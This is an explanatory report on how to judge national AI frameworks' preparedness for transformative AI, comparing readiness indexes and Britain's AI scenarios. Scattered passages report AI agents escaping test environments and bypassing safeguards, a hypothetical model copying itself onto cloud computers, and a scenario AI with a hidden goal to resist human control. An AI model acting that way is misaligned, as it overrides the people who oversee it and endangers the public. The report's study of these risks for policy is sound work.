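# Criteria for judging whether national AI frameworks are prepared for transformative AI

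## What it means for a country to be prepared for transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence (AI) whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution, whatever its design. A country is prepared to the extent that it could foresee, govern and withstand those effects. Governments have written AI strategies, passed AI laws and set up institutes to test AI models, but they designed most of these for the AI of their day, such as software that screens job applicants or supports a medical diagnosis. Measures that suit those uses can still fail if AI starts to change a whole economy within a few years.

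### Transformative AI, AGI, superintelligence and frontier AI

The idea of transformative AI goes back to Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 described a possible future AI that brings on a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His definition depends only on effects, so one brilliant system could meet it, as could a billion cheap and fairly ordinary ones. This breadth also makes it vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four published definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) notes that forecasters often put a number on the idea, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026)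 uses a stricter definition, which requires machines to perform every economically valuable task better than people do. A government that waited for AI to meet the strict definition would start preparing only after every job had gone, so Karnofsky's broader definition is the better guide for policy.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. This wording comes from *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), but other definitions differ. OpenAI's arguably includes physical labour as well. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the term for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Whether AGI already exists depends partly on the definition, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites work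 that classes present models as AGI. EU law has a similar-sounding category, the "general-purpose AI model", with a much lower threshold, since the model need only perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this standard by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

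Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the agents built on them, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. The systems that meet this definition change as the technology advances. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed amount of computing. Lawmakers often want something easier to measure, and some use a compute threshold, a legal cut-off based on the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model.

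AI could become transformative without reaching AGI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years, and nearly anyone could afford work that only the richest laboratories can afford now. They also suggest that change may come as a series of transformations, in which case countries would have to prepare more than once.

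AGI could also exist for a while without transforming anything. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when it is deployed in widely used products, and when productivity, jobs or national security later change measurably. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. These delays affect when a government needs to act. A model that can break into a power grid is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if the company is only using it internally and has not released it to the public, whereas labour policy can respond to changes in employment as they happen.

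By autumn 2026 parts of this were no longer hypothetical. On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) recorded that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry a week earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The newspaper also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. AISI is the best known of the AI security institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced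 AI models and are called AI safety institutes in some countries.

None of this proves that a second industrial revolution is coming. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", and Genewein and colleagues grant that even AGI may matter no more than the internet or the smartphone. Forecasts of when AGI may arrive differ by decades. But a government does not have to settle the argument before it acts. Sarma and colleagues compare governments to defence planners, who prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. The comparison works best for preparations that are cheap relative to the loss they would prevent, and is weaker for expensive ones. Negele and colleagues want Europe to prepare, but warn that premature investment could also cost a great deal.

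### The whole framework, not the famous law

A national AI framework is the complete set of a country's official AI laws, strategies, institutions, budgets and guidance. The EU counts as one jurisdiction here, although its member states carry out much of the work. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) argue for assessing the complete set as it stood on a stated date. Otherwise, an assessor could choose only the most flattering document or combine rules that were never in force at the same time.

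Comparing countries' AI statutes can give a badly misleading picture of how prepared they are. The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI safety, so it would rank near the bottom. Yet when the US company Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the UK's AISI was the only non-American body given access to assess its safety. Within a week, according to the CEPA article *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, AISI published an evaluation warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. The UK was able to do this because it had an institution with the necessary staff and relationships with companies.

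A detailed guideline may have no legal force, meaning that it does not bind those it addresses, and even a statute may provide only weak means of enforcement. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government request information, issue guidance and disclose non-compliance, but Prabhakar and colleagues point out that the Act contains no fines or criminal penalties for private companies.

### Using AI and being prepared for it

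Adoption readiness is how well a country could use AI and profit from it. Several of the best-known readiness indexes mainly measure adoption readiness, which is easy to mistake for preparedness.

A country can be ready to adopt AI without being prepared for transformative AI. Suppose a country has plenty of engineers and new data centres, and uses AI for hospital bookings, tax assessments and most of its banks' customer service. If a foreign developer releases a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen, and no official has the power to restrict it, the country has high adoption readiness but low preparedness. A neighbour with slow ministries and hardly any AI industry has low adoption readiness, but it is highly prepared if a public laboratory can examine a model before release and a regulator can suspend it the same day. Heavy use may even make the first country's position worse,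 since a model is harder to switch off once hospitals and banks depend on it.

Negele and colleagues treat competitive position as one of three dimensions of Europe's preparedness, alongside strategic awareness and the robustness of its policies. They note that Europe hosts about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, against roughly 75 per cent for the United States. Competitive position does matter, because foreign developers may ignore a state that has no chips, companies or specialists. But such assets contribute to preparedness only through what they let a government do, such as run its own tests or bargain for access. A composite index, which combines many weighted indicators into a single score, can obscure the difference between having assets and being able to act if it adds data centres and legal powers together.

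### Six functions and how they depend on each other

A prepared state must be able to perform six functions. A scenario from *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them. In it, an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers.

| Function | What the state must be able to do | What the escaped model would put to the test |
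|---|---|---|
| Foresee | Track AI progress and plan for more than one future | Whether any agency had considered such an escape |
| Test | Run capability evaluations: tests of what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous | Whether anyone outside the company knew the model could copy itself |
| Cover in law | Bring the relevant systems, companies and uses within the rules | Whether the rules apply to a model still in internal use |
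| Compel | Order companies to give access, restrict a model or shut it down | Whether an official can make the cloud provider cut it off |
| Respond | Run an emergency with a clear lead agency and a plan | Whether agencies know who is in charge |
| Absorb | Cushion the effects on jobs, public revenue and services that rely on foreign AI | Whether hospitals and banks can work while the cloud provider is down |

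A state that performs five of these well may still get little from them if it has no power to act on what it finds. In Britain, AISI can test a model and find it dangerous, but the company decides what happens next. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ. It listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, had reached much the same view in July. It found AISI's technical capacity world-class but disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In a statement on 30 November, Burnham urged nations to rally behind the principle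 that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The UK is some way from being able to honour that principle while its own test results oblige nobody to act.

AISI's lack of legal powers also weakens its testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI relies on the goodwill of the companies it examines. Earlier in 2026, AISI was the only foreign body with access to one Anthropic model. In September, Anthropic reportedly declined to give it access to a later model, Mythos 5.1, and AISI had no legal means of objecting. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* gave no confirmed reason. In October, the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their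 systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

Preparedness can fail at other points too. A regulator cannot use its powers on a system that the law does not cover. Poor foresight can also undermine a response that looks well prepared. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the preparations did not anticipate the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms.

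The same team tried to measure this dependence by rating whether governments could respond to a range of scenarios without each of 13 capabilities. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so the response would fail if any one of those 12 were missing. Biological scenarios had far fewer such capabilities. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, with at most two per capability in each scenario, and have not rated another 52 capabilities on their list. The count of 12 may well change, but the contrast between the two kinds of scenario is plausible because governments already have institutions for outbreaks and almost none for AI systems that escape human control.

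An average score is a poor guide to preparedness because a crisis may require all six functions to work at once. If each function works 80 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all six work together only about 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26), even though the average is 80 per cent. This estimate is rough, since real failures are not independent and not every crisis needs all six functions. But uneven profiles do seem to be common. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were stronger on institutions than on evaluation and verification.

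### Eight jurisdictions

The eight jurisdictions most useful to compare govern AI in quite different ways. The type of approach does not determine how many of the six functions a government can perform.

- The European Union has a comprehensive statute, the AI Act, with duties that vary by type of system and by a company's role.
- South Korea also has a comprehensive statute, the AI Basic Act, which combines duties with support for industry.
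- The United States relies on executive policy, a shifting mix of orders, directives and requests to companies that Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes.
- The United Kingdom leaves AI to existing regulators, who apply common principles within their own fields.
- Japan works mainly through guidance, with a statute behind it.
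- Singapore works through guidance too, in the form of detailed voluntary frameworks alongside sectoral law.
- India combines voluntary AI guidance with a binding law on personal data.
- China writes targeted rules for particular services, such as generative AI, and has no single AI law.

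## What AI readiness indexes measure

An AI readiness index scores and ranks countries on how prepared they are to use or govern AI. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) traces the practice to a proposal by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, which led to Stanford University's first AI Index in late 2017. Of the many indexes since, four cover enough countries and enough of government to be possible measures of preparedness. They come from the consultancy Oxford Insights, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a group of Beijing institutes, and a South African think tank. Most of their indicators measure how ready countries are to adopt AI or whether they have policies on it, and very few would change if AGI arrived.

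### From indicators to a single score

All four are composite indexes. The compilers choose indicators, convert them to a common scale (normalisation), decide how much each one counts (weighting) and add them up. The Beijing index, called AGILE, is a good example because Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, publish their formulas. They use 43 indicators. Some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an AI strategy, and earn 100 points or none. Others are quantities, such as the number of data centres, which the basic formula converts like this:

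score = 50 + 25 × (country's value − average of all countries) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely countries differ. A country at the average scores 50, a country one standard deviation above it scores 75, and scores are capped at 0 and 100. Scores of this kind are relative, so no country's score would fall if a new AI system made every country equally less safe.

AGILE then averages the indicators into 17 dimensions, the dimensions into four pillars and the pillars into a total. Equal averaging at each level gives individual indicators very unequal weight. One pillar has only two dimensions, and one of those has a single indicator, the number of reported AI incidents, which therefore makes up an eighth of the total. Having a comprehensive AI law is one of three indicators in one of seven dimensions of another pillar, so it makes up about 1.2 per cent (¼ × ⅐ ×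 ⅓), about a tenth of the weight given to incidents. Because the incident indicator counts reports, thorough press coverage of incidents lowers a country's score.

Missing data adds more guesswork. When a country has no current or earlier figure for a measure, Zeng and colleagues estimate it from the country's other scores, so a country with high scores elsewhere gets a higher estimate.

### Capacity to use AI

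Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index 2025 has the widest coverage, with 195 countries and 69 indicators in 14 dimensions. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) compiled it and grouped the dimensions into six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion (roughly, the AI industry and its workforce), and resilience. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition instead measures to what extent a government can "harness AI to benefit the public".

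The resilience pillar comes closest to measuring preparedness. It covers how a government manages the social, economic and environmental effects of widespread AI, including whether it monitors and prepares for new risks to national security. But it appears to make up only 10 per cent of the total score, so a country that scored zero on resilience could still score 90 out of 100. The published totals for the leading countries fit weights of 25 per cent each for infrastructure and for development and diffusion, 15 per cent each for governance and public sector adoption, and 10 per cent each for policy capacity and resilience.

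The United States leads the Oxford Insights index with a score of 88.36, followed by France (80.81) and the United Kingdom (77.75). On resilience alone, Denmark ranks first and the United States ninth. There is no correct way to weight the index's six pillars, but Oxford Insights bases half the score on computing, data, industry and talent. If all six pillars counted equally, Denmark would rise from 11th to fifth overall and China would fall from eighth to 12th.

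China's ranking is uncertain for other reasons too. Iida and colleagues think it understates the country's real capabilities, because outsiders can see little of what its government does with AI. China also rose from 23rd to eighth in the year the method changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise was progress. The first published ranking, reported in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025), was also wrong. The corrected edition of January 2026 moved China from sixth to eighth, South Korea from eighth to fifth and the Philippines from 49th to 43rd.

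The IMF's AI Preparedness Index sounds closer to a measure of preparedness for transformative AI. It covers 174 countries in four areas: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025), a comparison of the leading indexes, describes the IMF index's focus as social protection, flexible labour markets and adaptable regulation. In the 2023 scores, the United States came third with 77, Estonia fifth with 76 and China 29th with 64.

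These are useful things to know about a country facing gradual changes in work. Levy Yeyati found a correlation of 0.93 (1 would be perfect) between the IMF's "preparedness" scores and the "readiness" scores in Oxford Insights' 2023 edition, so the two indexes rank countries in much the same way. This is probably partly because both track wealth and general administrative competence. Composite indexes also use data from each other. According to *Data Critique*, Oxford Insights' older three-pillar version drew its infrastructure scores partly from indexes by the United Nations and the mobile phone industry.

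Suppose an American company developed AGI next month and kept it for internal use. The IMF score would hardly move, since the country would have the same schools, broadband and labour laws as before. The Oxford Insights score might well go up, because the United States would have a stronger AI industry. The country would look readier just as its government faced a far harder problem. Only the resilience pillar could lower the Oxford Insights score, by ten points at most.

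### Rules on paper and rules in practice

AGILE includes just 40 countries but covers governance in more detail. One of its pillars records whether a country has an AI strategy, a governance body, national principles, impact assessments, standards and laws, and whether it takes part in international agreements. Most of these are yes-or-no indicators. All 40 countries have a strategy, so that indicator no longer distinguishes between them. A comprehensive AI law scores 100 points if it is in force and 50 if it is a draft or, like South Korea's at the time, has passed but not taken effect. The score doesn't depend on what the law contains, so a law without penalties scores the same as one with heavy fines.

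China leads AGILE with 70.1 points and the United States is second with 69.9. Zeng and colleagues attribute America's fall from first place mainly to its more lenient policy, including the repeal of Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. Losing 50 points on the indicator for comprehensive laws would lower a country's overall score by about 0.6 points, three times the gap between the two, so a single decision about how to classify an executive order could determine which country ranks first. The gap is small enough that the result can be explained without assuming that a publicly funded Beijing team favoured China. In July 2026 the United States ranked first and China second in another Chinese index, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

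Several AGILE indicators would change if AGI arrived, including the number of large AI systems, private investment, reported incidents and public trust. These measure how AI is advancing and how people feel about it. The index also counts research papers on AI safety and gives countries credit for attending the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. None of its indicators records whether a government can test a frontier model itself or order a company to shut one down.

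The Global Index on Responsible AI goes furthest in checking whether governments carry out their AI policies. Its second edition, released in Cape Town on 8 July 2026 according to Financial Nigeria, compares 135 countries on human rights and AI. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that a local expert in each country gathered evidence on whether policies exist and whether they are being implemented. These experts found evidence of implementation in only 55 per cent of the cases where a policy was active. Of 215 recent AI policies, 164 were not binding.

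Norway leads with 74.66, ahead of Italy and Ireland. The United States scores 53.34 and China 43.58. The Kyrgyz Republic, with 51.64, scores higher than both South Korea and Singapore, although Oxford Insights ranks it 119th, South Korea fifth and Singapore seventh. The two results can both be right, since this index measures how well countries protect rights and Oxford Insights measures how well they can make use of AI. Neither shows which of the three countries could cope with a dangerous model.

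AGI would affect scores in the Global Center on AI Governance's index slowly, as governments wrote new rules or experts documented new abuses. The index's labour indicators are the most relevant to transformative AI. The Center found policies on retraining in 72 countries but policies to protect workers in only 39. Retraining is the weaker safeguard if AI can soon do the new jobs too.

### Why the rankings disagree

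A country's rank depends heavily on the index. The table uses the latest Oxford Insights ranking. For the other three indexes, it uses the ranks that Levy Yeyati compiled, and those for the Responsible AI index come from its first edition.

| Country | Oxford Insights 2025 | IMF 2023 | AGILE 2025 | Responsible AI 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
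| China | 8 | 29 | 1 | 32 |
| Estonia | 21 | 5 | not covered | 6 |
| India | 27 | 65 | 34 | 25 |

To measure the disagreement, Levy Yeyati began with five indexes: those of Oxford Insights and the IMF, Tortoise Media's index of AI industries, Stanford's index of AI "vibrancy", and a digital economy index from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). He correlated the scores in each pair, using the countries that both covered, and found an average correlation of 0.47. The average fell to 0.33 when he included AGILE and the Responsible AI index, though an appendix attributes the fall to AGILE alone. Two indexes with a correlation of 0.47 share only about 22 per cent of their variation, and at 0.33 they share about 11 per cent.

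The averages probably exaggerate the problem. The OECD index isn't specifically about AI, and Stanford's covers only 36 countries, which tends to weaken correlations if those countries are similar. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that differences in coverage and dates may account for some of the result. His figures on governance alone are more troubling. Oxford Insights' governance scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the IMF's scores for regulation and ethics, but only 0.15 with AGILE's scores for governance instruments, so two indexes meant to cover AI governance gave almost unrelated results.

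Levy Yeyati gives five causes:

- Compilers define AI readiness differently. Stanford emphasises research, for example, and Oxford Insights emphasises government.
- They measure what is easy to count, which favours countries that publish a lot in English and misses informal innovation such as Kenya's mobile money services.
- Their data lag behind the technology.
- They apply one framework to countries as different as Norway and Nigeria.
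- Political assumptions about what good AI policy looks like influence the choice of indicators, and governments then adapt their policies to suit.

The peer-reviewed version, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), replaces the last of these with "misalignment with systemic transformation", though it still warns about governments chasing scores. For transformative AI, the lag may be the most serious of the five. AGILE's evidence on laws and strategies stops in March 2025 and the Responsible AI index's in September 2025, so neither index could reflect the AI agents that escaped their test environments in 2026.

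### Do governments write strategies to climb the rankings?

Levy Yeyati argues that governments "invest for the index", spending money on what raises a score instead of what their citizens need. His best example is Saudi Arabia, whose 2024 data and AI strategy aims to rank the country among the top 15 in AI. He also says that the United Arab Emirates created AI ministries and recruited foreign talent partly to rise in innovation rankings. The Saudi target shows that at least one government treats a ranking as an objective, but not that it would otherwise have spent the money better.

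Levy Yeyati says that several Latin American governments have published AI strategies just to be seen, often in English and with negligible budgets, but he calls the evidence anecdotal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that national strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago. This could be because governments are chasing index rankings, or because latecomers are catching up for ordinary reasons.

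Governments have an incentive to produce documents that raise their scores. Oxford Insights invites them to send in evidence for its next edition, and documents are the easiest evidence to send. Egypt and Serbia both score a perfect 100 for policy capacity, higher than the United States, while Switzerland scores 39. These scores seem unlikely to reflect how well each state could carry out a difficult policy.

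An index's influence can also be benign. EWMI's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)* reports that the first edition informed AI policy in Kenya and Colombia, though EWMI, as a project partner, has an interest in saying so. Influence is more of a concern when a government can raise its score without becoming more capable, which is easy where publishing a strategy earns points and harder where an outside expert looks for evidence that the policy is working.

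As a remedy, Levy Yeyati proposes a scorecard that doesn't rank countries and lets each one choose the modules and weights that suit its goals. This would remove the incentive to outrank other countries, but a government with no emergency plan for AI could choose modules that don't assess emergency planning.

### The case for adoption indexes

Much of this criticism has a fair answer, which is that the indexes were designed to measure something else. Iida and colleagues, for example, set out to measure whether governments can use AI for public benefit. Their pillar scores may be quite helpful to a finance minister deciding whether to invest in data centres or training.

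Adoption capacity also helps a state govern AI. Officials who buy and run AI systems learn how those systems fail. A government with its own computing power can test models on it, and one with good digital services can get money quickly to people who lose their jobs. The OECD's *Digital governments at a turning point* makes a related point when it calls on governments to anticipate change and reorganise quickly to protect people from evolving risks. Britain seems to support this, since it ranks third in Oxford Insights' index and has the best-known AI security institute.

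A country can score well on an AI readiness index and still lack the power it would need in an emergency. Oxford Insights gives Britain 92.27 for governance and the third-highest resilience score in the world, yet the British government still has no power to halt the deployment of a dangerous model.

Low scores may be more informative than high ones. South Sudan scores under 5 for governance and under 2 for public sector adoption, and a state with such scores is unlikely to be able to examine a frontier model or manage a sudden loss of jobs. These indexes are better at identifying countries that lack the basics than at showing which of the top-scoring countries are prepared. Distinguishing among the top scorers requires questions about advanced AI, such as those in the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries.

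### Reading the strategies themselves

Nearly every large country now has an AI strategy, so the contents are worth comparing. LSE Business Review's *How countries write their AI futures* reports a text-based analysis on x.Machina, a platform for mapping AI governance that Elise Antoine and Adam Chalmers co-founded. The analysis found that governments combine aims such as economic growth and public sector reform in more varied ways than the familiar American, European and Chinese models suggest. Sorting countries into those three camps therefore gives little information about any one country's plans.

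*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) compares the design of 74 national and three regional strategies. It treats an updated strategy as a separate document, so readers can see how a government's plans change. AGILE gives a country no extra credit for revising its strategy, although a government writing a plan in 2019 could hardly have anticipated the AI of 2026.

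A strategy can also be internally inconsistent. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) checks whether governments' goals match their foresight methods and the policy instruments they propose. This is a better test than whether a strategy exists, because a government that promises safe AI but proposes only research grants has not said how it will make AI safe. The study is small and gives its sample size only as "15-20" strategies.

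Text comparisons, like indexes that count documents, measure only what governments write down. A government may promise in its strategy to monitor advanced AI without giving any agency the staff to do it, and some of the most useful preparation may not appear in any strategy. Text comparisons are most useful for finding out whether a government has considered a problem, but an assessor still has to check who is working on it and with what budget.

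## How governments track and plan for advanced AI

Government foresight on advanced AI has four steps. Officials monitor what the best models can do, build scenarios of where the technology might go, test their policies against those scenarios, and decide in advance which signs would make them change a plan. Britain does the first two steps well, and other governments do parts of them. There is much less public evidence of the last two, which are the ones that change what a government does.

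### From monitoring to a change of plan

Monitoring starts with measuring capability. One widely used measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR gives a model software tasks and works out how long each would take a skilled person. It then finds the task length at which the model succeeds about half the time. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites METR figures of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling roughly every three months.

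The measure covers only software, and a model gets credit for tasks that it fails half the time, so a finance ministry can't use it to predict when AI will replace accountants. Governments also have to watch other things. Negele and colleagues list trends in capability, effects on society, implications for national security, and the position of rival countries.

A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail for officials to work out what they would do in it. Unlike a forecast, it doesn't need a probability, which helps when experts disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive.

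A government can test a policy by asking how it would fare in each scenario. Suppose a labour ministry plans to retrain redundant office workers as junior programmers. In four of the five British scenarios, AI writes all or nearly all code by 2030, and in the fifth it has a substantial advantage over human programmers. The plan looks poor in all five, so the ministry can reconsider it without knowing which scenario will occur.

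The final step is to set triggers. A useful trigger specifies a measurement, a level, an official and an action. The same ministry might decide that if graduate hiring in the most exposed occupations falls by a fifth within a year, the minister will extend unemployment benefit from six months to twelve. Without a trigger, officials who notice the fall still have to argue about what it means, who should act and who will pay.

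A trigger also has to depend on something the government can see. In the fastest British scenario, publicly available models are about six months behind the best ones, so a trigger based on released products would go off about six months late.

### How Britain built its five scenarios

In 2023, the Government Office for Science, which reports to the chief scientific adviser, wrote its first set of AI scenarios for 2030, but it did not publish them until April 2025. More than 70 experts contributed. They chose five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 possible combinations. The office compared every outcome with every other and discarded the combinations that were implausible or incoherent. That left 13, from which the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

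For the June 2026 edition, the office worked with the technology ministry and the AI Security Institute, the government's main source of technical knowledge about frontier models. They rewrote the evidence and all the scenarios but kept most of the framework. They added job losses as a sixth uncertainty, since firms can use AI widely without replacing many people. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, and even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than today's. The office doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that departments can add their own policies and see what difference they make.

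| 2026 scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Capability score | Closest earlier scenario | Main changes in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | 1 | AI Disappoints | Adoption cut from 2 to 1 |
| Open Frontier | The same, but models that anyone can download come close to the best | 1 | AI Wild West | Capability cut from 3 to 1 |
| Augmented Growth | Matches an average person at most cognitive tasks | 3 | None | New scenario |
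| Transformation Economy | The same, from 2029 | 3 | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Adoption raised from 3 to 5 |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from 2029 | 5 | AI on a Knife Edge | Safety cut from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |

Three of the five scenarios contain something close to AGI by 2030. The office advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on that threshold, partly because AGI has no agreed definition and partly because AI could transform society before reaching it.

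How a scenario turns out depends on more than AI capability. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, but unemployment reaches recession levels in Transformation Economy and stays stable in Augmented Growth, because law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks there. A department that tracked only what models can do would not know which of the two scenarios was developing.

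The biggest revision is to the fastest scenario, now called Take-Off, whose predecessor scored 4 out of 5 for safety. In Take-Off, the leading AI system has picked up a hidden goal during training, to resist human control. Its developers have dismissed the warning signs, and it now runs critical systems. Part of the change comes from the office merging in an older scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, that already scored 1 for safety. Even so, the British government's planning material now has no scenario in which AI takes off and remains safe. This omission is odd, since a department might want to know what a good outcome at that speed would require.

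The two slowest scenarios may soon be out of date. They assume that by 2030 AI can do software tasks that would take an experienced person days. METR's measure was 12 hours in February 2026, and two more doublings would bring it to 48 hours, which is more than a working week. That would take about six months at the recent pace, or 14 months at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months, which the office also cites. The comparison is rough because METR's test is easier than real work. But a government that takes over a year to publish its scenarios, as Britain did with the first set, risks planning for slower progress than has already occurred.

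### Did any policy change?

Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, writes in her foreword that departments have used the earlier scenarios to stress-test policies and explore the effects of AI. She gives no example of a policy that changed as a result.

The fullest account of a department using the scenarios comes from the Department of Health and Social Care. Its officials chose the three scenarios that assume highly capable AI: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. They extended each one further into the future and examined what it would mean for patients, staff, and the health and care systems. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, coded the transcripts by theme, and used the results to refine the scenarios. The department said it wanted to stress-test its strategies and find actions that would work in several futures,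 but the published account doesn't identify any strategies that failed the test or any actions that would work across those futures.

Departments may well have changed policies without saying so, since much advice to ministers stays private. But outside assessors can only give a government credit for changes they can see.

The UK government's five AI scenarios also lack triggers. The Government Office for Science asks departments how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would need to measure. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists this among six actions recommended to departments. Because each department has to find its own answer, the thirteen government bodies that joined the workshops, from the Treasury to the Ministry of Defence, could end up with thirteen sets of indicators or none.

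This is defensible in areas such as hospitals, because the office only advises and the health department knows better than any central unit what to look for. The argument doesn't extend to AI capability, which is the same for every department. According to Negele and colleagues, the AI Security Institute has a strategic awareness team whose job includes tracking indicators and warning signs for senior decision makers. Britain therefore has people watching the technology and a set of scenarios to compare it with, but it has not published anything that connects the two, such as a list of the developments that would move the government from planning for Augmented Growth to planning for Take-Off.

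### Uneven awareness in Europe

Britain is nevertheless ahead of its neighbours. A December 2025 study by Negele and colleagues at RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, found that European governments' awareness of frontier AI was uneven. The continent has no leading AI developers, so its policymakers often depend on outsiders for information and struggle to judge technical claims.

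The researchers estimated that at least 300 people in the British technology ministry and its AI Security Institute worked on AI policy or on understanding where AI was going. No official figure exists, and the estimate rests on a government source. The EU's counterpart is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Unlike the British institute, it has legal powers to demand information. But Negele and colleagues judged it too small to keep even the EU's own institutions informed, let alone 27 national governments, and its pay scales and slow hiring make it hard to recruit specialists. It also has no mandate for defence or national security, which remain with the member states.

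Those states have organised themselves differently. France has joined several existing institutes into a body called INESIA, which can work on national security, though critics fear that the partners will compete or withhold information from each other. Germany has AI units in the chancellery and five ministries but no central body to combine their knowledge. At the time of the study, it had also stayed out of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, where governments share what they learn.

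This evidence shows which governments have people assigned to the task, but a small team with good contacts could still be better informed than a large one. Negele and colleagues did not test what ministers in Paris or Berlin know about AI, but their conclusion that awareness is uneven is still convincing, because a government without specialists has few ways to check what AI companies tell it. They consider this one of the easier gaps to close, since Europe has the experts and mainly lacks the political will to hire them.

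To raise the subject to the level of heads of government, they propose an AGI Preparedness Report. The president of the Commission would commission it from someone with both technical credibility and high political standing, on the model of Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. As Negele and colleagues set out, it would address three questions:

- How can Europe benefit economically from AGI while remaining sovereign?
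- How can its institutions and societies prepare for rapid change?
- How can it strengthen international stability and security?

Under the proposal, the work would ideally finish within six months and the results would go to the European Council, where the national leaders meet. Presenting to the Council is the most valuable part of the plan, because a report on its agenda would require 27 leaders to respond in some way, whereas the British scenarios went to departments, which could ignore them. The proposal's weakness is that it covers only the early steps of foresight and would not commit the EU to act when a particular sign appeared.

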